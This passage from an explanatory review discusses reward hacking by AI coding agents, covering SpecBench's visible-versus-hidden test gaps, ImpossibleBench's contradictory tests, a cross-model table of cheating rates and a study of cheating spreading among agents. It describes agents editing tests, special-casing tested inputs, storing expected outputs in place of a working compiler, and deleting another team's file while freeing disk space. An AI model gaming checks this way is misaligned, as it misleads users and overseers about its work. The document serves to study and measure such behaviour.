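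None of the agents with access to the acceptance tests wrote any tests of their own. One GPT run had access but never ran the suite, and it produced a properly reusable library that passed 161 tests, much like the runs without access. Although this is only one run, it suggests that agents bypassed the library because they were using the tests as they worked, not just because they had access to them.

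Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. But the tests didn't check whether the code was reusable. The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

### Features that work separately but not together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible and hidden tests on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for a data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering tables separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query. The measure is a simple difference:

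```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

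They call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate shortcuts were rare, and most of the gap came from more ordinary failures. For example, one agent built each feature of a database separately, so the features couldn't share information, and the database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. In the clearest case of a deliberate shortcut, an agent asked for a compiler wrote a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score.

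Adding visible tests didn't reliably help. When the researchers added tests that combine features, the average gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. If agents had only been ignoring whatever the tests left out, the extra tests should have closed most of the gaps. Some of these combinations were probably hard to build. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which fits that explanation.

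A test suite can also leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed an established collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. The collection used during development contained only valid programs.

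In an earlier experiment in the same paper, agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of that code on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. More tasks improved on the visible score than on the hidden one, and the difference grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. The researchers also tried having the model review its history for signs of reward hacking each time the visible score improved. With this review, the share of tasks where only the visible score improved fell from 79% to 59%. On a set of algorithm problems, however, the same review raised that share from 44% to 65%, so self-criticism didn't reliably help. Code can run faster on its own but not in a larger program without any trick being involved, so the figures for graphics code also include some honest failures.

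### Tests that contradict the specification

A gap between test scores can't show whether an agent took a shortcut or failed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests for tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the task description, so that an agent can't pass honestly. A "one-off" task changes a single expected result. For the shipping function, shipping would still be free in the description for orders of 50 or more, but a test would expect a charge of 5 for an order of 50. A "conflicting" task keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the suite would expect both 0 and 5 for the same order.

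The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would fail the tests, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut. Some agents edited the tests anyway, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve small, self-contained programs. These models date from 2025, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. What raised or lowered them is probably more lasting:

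- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, strict wording only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could report a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and prevented edits, but not special treatment in the code.
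- **Repeated attempts.** Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

The last result matters for any feedback loop, because retries that let an agent fix its mistakes also give it more chances to find a shortcut.

### Changing the code or changing the test

Zhong and colleagues could count an edited test as cheating because they had forbidden edits. When an agent writes its own tests, editing one is often right. For example, if its test wrongly expects free shipping on an order of 20, the agent should correct the test.

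Suppose instead that the agent has written the faulty shipping function, along with a correct test that expects a charge of 0 for an order of 50. The test fails, and the agent can make its suite pass in several ways:

| What the agent changes | Its own suite | A hidden test: order of 50, expects 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the function to use `>=` | Passes | Passes |
| Changes the expected charge to 5 | Passes | Fails |
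| Asserts only that the charge is not negative | Passes | Fails |
| Deletes the test | Passes | Fails |

An agent that has misread "from 50" will change the expected charge to 5 in good faith, so an honest mistake and a deliberate shortcut can produce the same files. If the agent is allowed to change both the program and the tests, a pass doesn't rule out any program, because the agent can always write tests that match whatever its program does. Some co-evolving training methods keep the coder and the tester in separate models partly for this reason.

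Fixing the tests before coding starts leaves only the first of these changes, but an agent that can read the tests may still aim at them. A function that simply looked up the answers for orders of 30, 50 and 80 would pass a suite containing only those orders, and a hidden test on an order of 60 could expose it. Sion and April define the difference this makes over many tasks:

```
evaluation gap = P(program passes the visible tests)
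                 − P(program passes the hidden tests)
```

For an agent that revises until its own tests pass, the first probability is close to 1. The gap is then roughly the share of finished programs that fail the hidden tests, and the agent can't measure that share with its own tests.

Hidden tests can still influence what an agent builds if it sees their results. Claude ran Ma and colleagues' suite between 35 and 114 times per attempt, and the results shaped what both models built. When the agents saw no results, they left much of the work undone. An organisation with a fixed acceptance suite could let the agent run part of it and keep the rest for a final check, as SpecBench does. The final check would also have to cover requirements such as reusability, which none of the 222 tests covered.

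### Cheating rates in current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives a recent comparison of 20 models. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
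| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Gemini 3.8 Flash figure also appears in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest scores.

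For someone using one of those models, deliberate cheating now looks like a smaller problem than the weak and mistaken tests described earlier. The choice of model matters a great deal, since the highest rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest. But Gray Swan's scores cover more than cheating on software tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. Readers can also learn little from the scores about behaviour like that of Ma and colleagues' agents, which broke no rule about the tests but still didn't deliver what the user asked for.

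Cheating rates also depend on what agents are told and what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A developer who runs dozens of agents on one project therefore can't assume that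 each will behave as it does when tested alone.
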